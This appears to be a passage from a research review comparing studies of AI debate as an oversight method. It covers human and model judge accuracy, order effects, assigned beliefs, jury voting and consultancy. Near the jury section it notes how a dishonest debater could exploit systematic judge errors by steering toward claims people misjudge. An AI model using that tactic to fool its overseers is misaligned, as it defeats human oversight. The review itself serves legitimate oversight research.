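| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
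| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were significant. The study's title accurately describes how debate changed people's and models' answers, but it could mislead readers about who was right more often. Only Gemma ended up less accurate than the people. The best way to get the right answer to one of these questions would have been to ask one of the five larger models, in most cases without a debate.

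The three small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. The figures for Gemma were 67.7% and 27.3%. Carro and colleagues presented every debate in both orders and averaged the results, so much of the apparent harm from debate comes from these models favoring whichever argument they read first.

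To test whether debate could correct a model's mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues assigned each judge a general belief that was true in half the runs and false in the other half. This lowered the larger models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. The debates then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, gains similar to people's. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed on average.

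Debate affected people and some of the models differently, which is not visible in those averages. People who started with the wrong general belief gained the most from debate, with accuracy rising from 20.0% to 44.4%. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, reading both sides strengthened whatever belief the researchers had assigned. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when that belief was false and rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when it was true. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy shifted in the same directions by smaller amounts.

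A judge model that keeps its assigned belief after a debate may just be following instructions. Carro and colleagues prompted the judges to rely only on the assigned belief and the debate, not on general knowledge, and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that these instructions may conflict.

### Why the two studies disagree about AI judges

Rahman and colleagues present AI judges as promising overseers, while Carro and colleagues warn against relying on them. Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Rahman and colleagues mainly compare AI judges' accuracy after a debate, while Carro and colleagues focus on how much the debate changed that accuracy. GPT-4o may have learned many of the COVID-19 facts in training, in which case its score reflects both that training and the debate.

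The studies conflict on the effect of assigning beliefs to a model. GPT-4o with a persona reached 78.5% on the COVID-19 claims, but no large model with an assigned belief got above 61% on the technology questions. The most likely reason is that the technology beliefs nearly determined the answer. A model told to believe that supersonic aircraft don't exist can hardly accept that a government banned them. Before any debate, models' answers matched their assigned belief 87% of the time. A persona's opinion of vaccines has little bearing on whether, for example, talking produces droplets that stay in the air for several minutes, so the model could still use its own knowledge.

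Debate beat consultancy with every AI judge in Rahman and colleagues' study. It had no advantage in Carro and colleagues' study with Claude Sonnet 4, the only model they tested on both debate and consultancy. The COVID-19 debaters could cite articles, whereas the technology debaters had only their own assertions. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy also has less room to improve than Khan and colleagues' AI judge, which could not know the story and started at 48%.

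Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This fits the AI results fairly well. The people in their study did change their minds, but they had held their initial beliefs with an average confidence of only 58 out of 100, compared with 85 for Claude Sonnet 4's assigned beliefs. Kenton and colleagues found that debate can hurt judges that are much weaker than the debaters or are the same model. This may also help explain the AI results, though people are presumably much weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on these topics and still benefited.

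### Voting and juries

One way to reduce errors is to have several people judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three, with the members of each group having read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest for people in the study. Both gains were significant, but after the debate the weighted vote was right for only two more groups than the simple majority.

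Some of the larger gain comes from majority voting rather than from individuals learning more from the debate. If three people are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. A 13-point rise in individual accuracy, like the one for these 216 people, can therefore produce a larger rise in the majority's accuracy. For example, if individual accuracy rises from 47% to 60%, the majority's accuracy rises from 45.5% to 64.8%, a gain of 19 points.

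By the same formula, larger juries are less accurate when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If individual accuracy is 40%, a jury of three is right 35% of the time and a jury of seven 29%. This is a problem if people make the same mistakes for the same reasons. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

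After a debate, groups of three in which most members started with the right general belief reached 83.3% accuracy by majority vote. Groups in which most members started with the wrong belief improved from 19.4% to 41.7%, but were still wrong more often than right.

One set of participants discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. This did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with two AI judges didn't significantly improve people's accuracy either. These results favor collecting separate votes, which is also cheaper.

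AI juries had similar difficulties. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than three, whether they voted or discussed the debate. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels without that requirement, outnumbered copies with the right answer gave it up more often than outnumbered copies with the wrong answer corrected theirs.

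Discussion did raise accuracy in panels of seven that mixed different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports the case for diverse juries, but the members also had different demographic personas, which may have contributed to the improvement.

None of these experiments tests a jury against a debater that looks for claims people tend to misjudge. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements. In a debate that breaks a question into smaller and smaller claims, a dishonest debater could steer toward the ones people tend to misjudge, and average accuracy over 100 preselected questions would not measure how often that works.

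### Cooperative debaters and mostly correct AI

All the debaters in these experiments were competing. Carro and colleagues told theirs that winning was the main objective and forbade them to concede. The results therefore don't show whether collaborative debate, as Chen and colleagues define it, would help people more or less than competitive debate.

Collaboration between debaters might prevent some of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues recorded. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence, which a collaborative opponent might have supplied. But in 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from that debater. More evidence would not necessarily prevent this, and a collaborative transcript with many checks and concessions might make a key argument easier to miss.

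An accurate verdict does not show that the debate resembled the judge's own reasoning. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to explain their final judgment but not their initial one, so any reasons they shared with the debaters could have come from the debate.

These studies also differ from real oversight because their consultants defended the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case for training on human feedback. A real assistant would usually be right, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) emphasizes how hard it is to help people who know that an AI is usually but not always correct. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts everything it says will also be right 90% of the time, and a debate would have to improve on that.

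A comparison of collaborative debate, competitive debate and a mostly correct assistant would also need more participants. A study in which each person judges one case needs about 390 people per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy at the 5% significance level.
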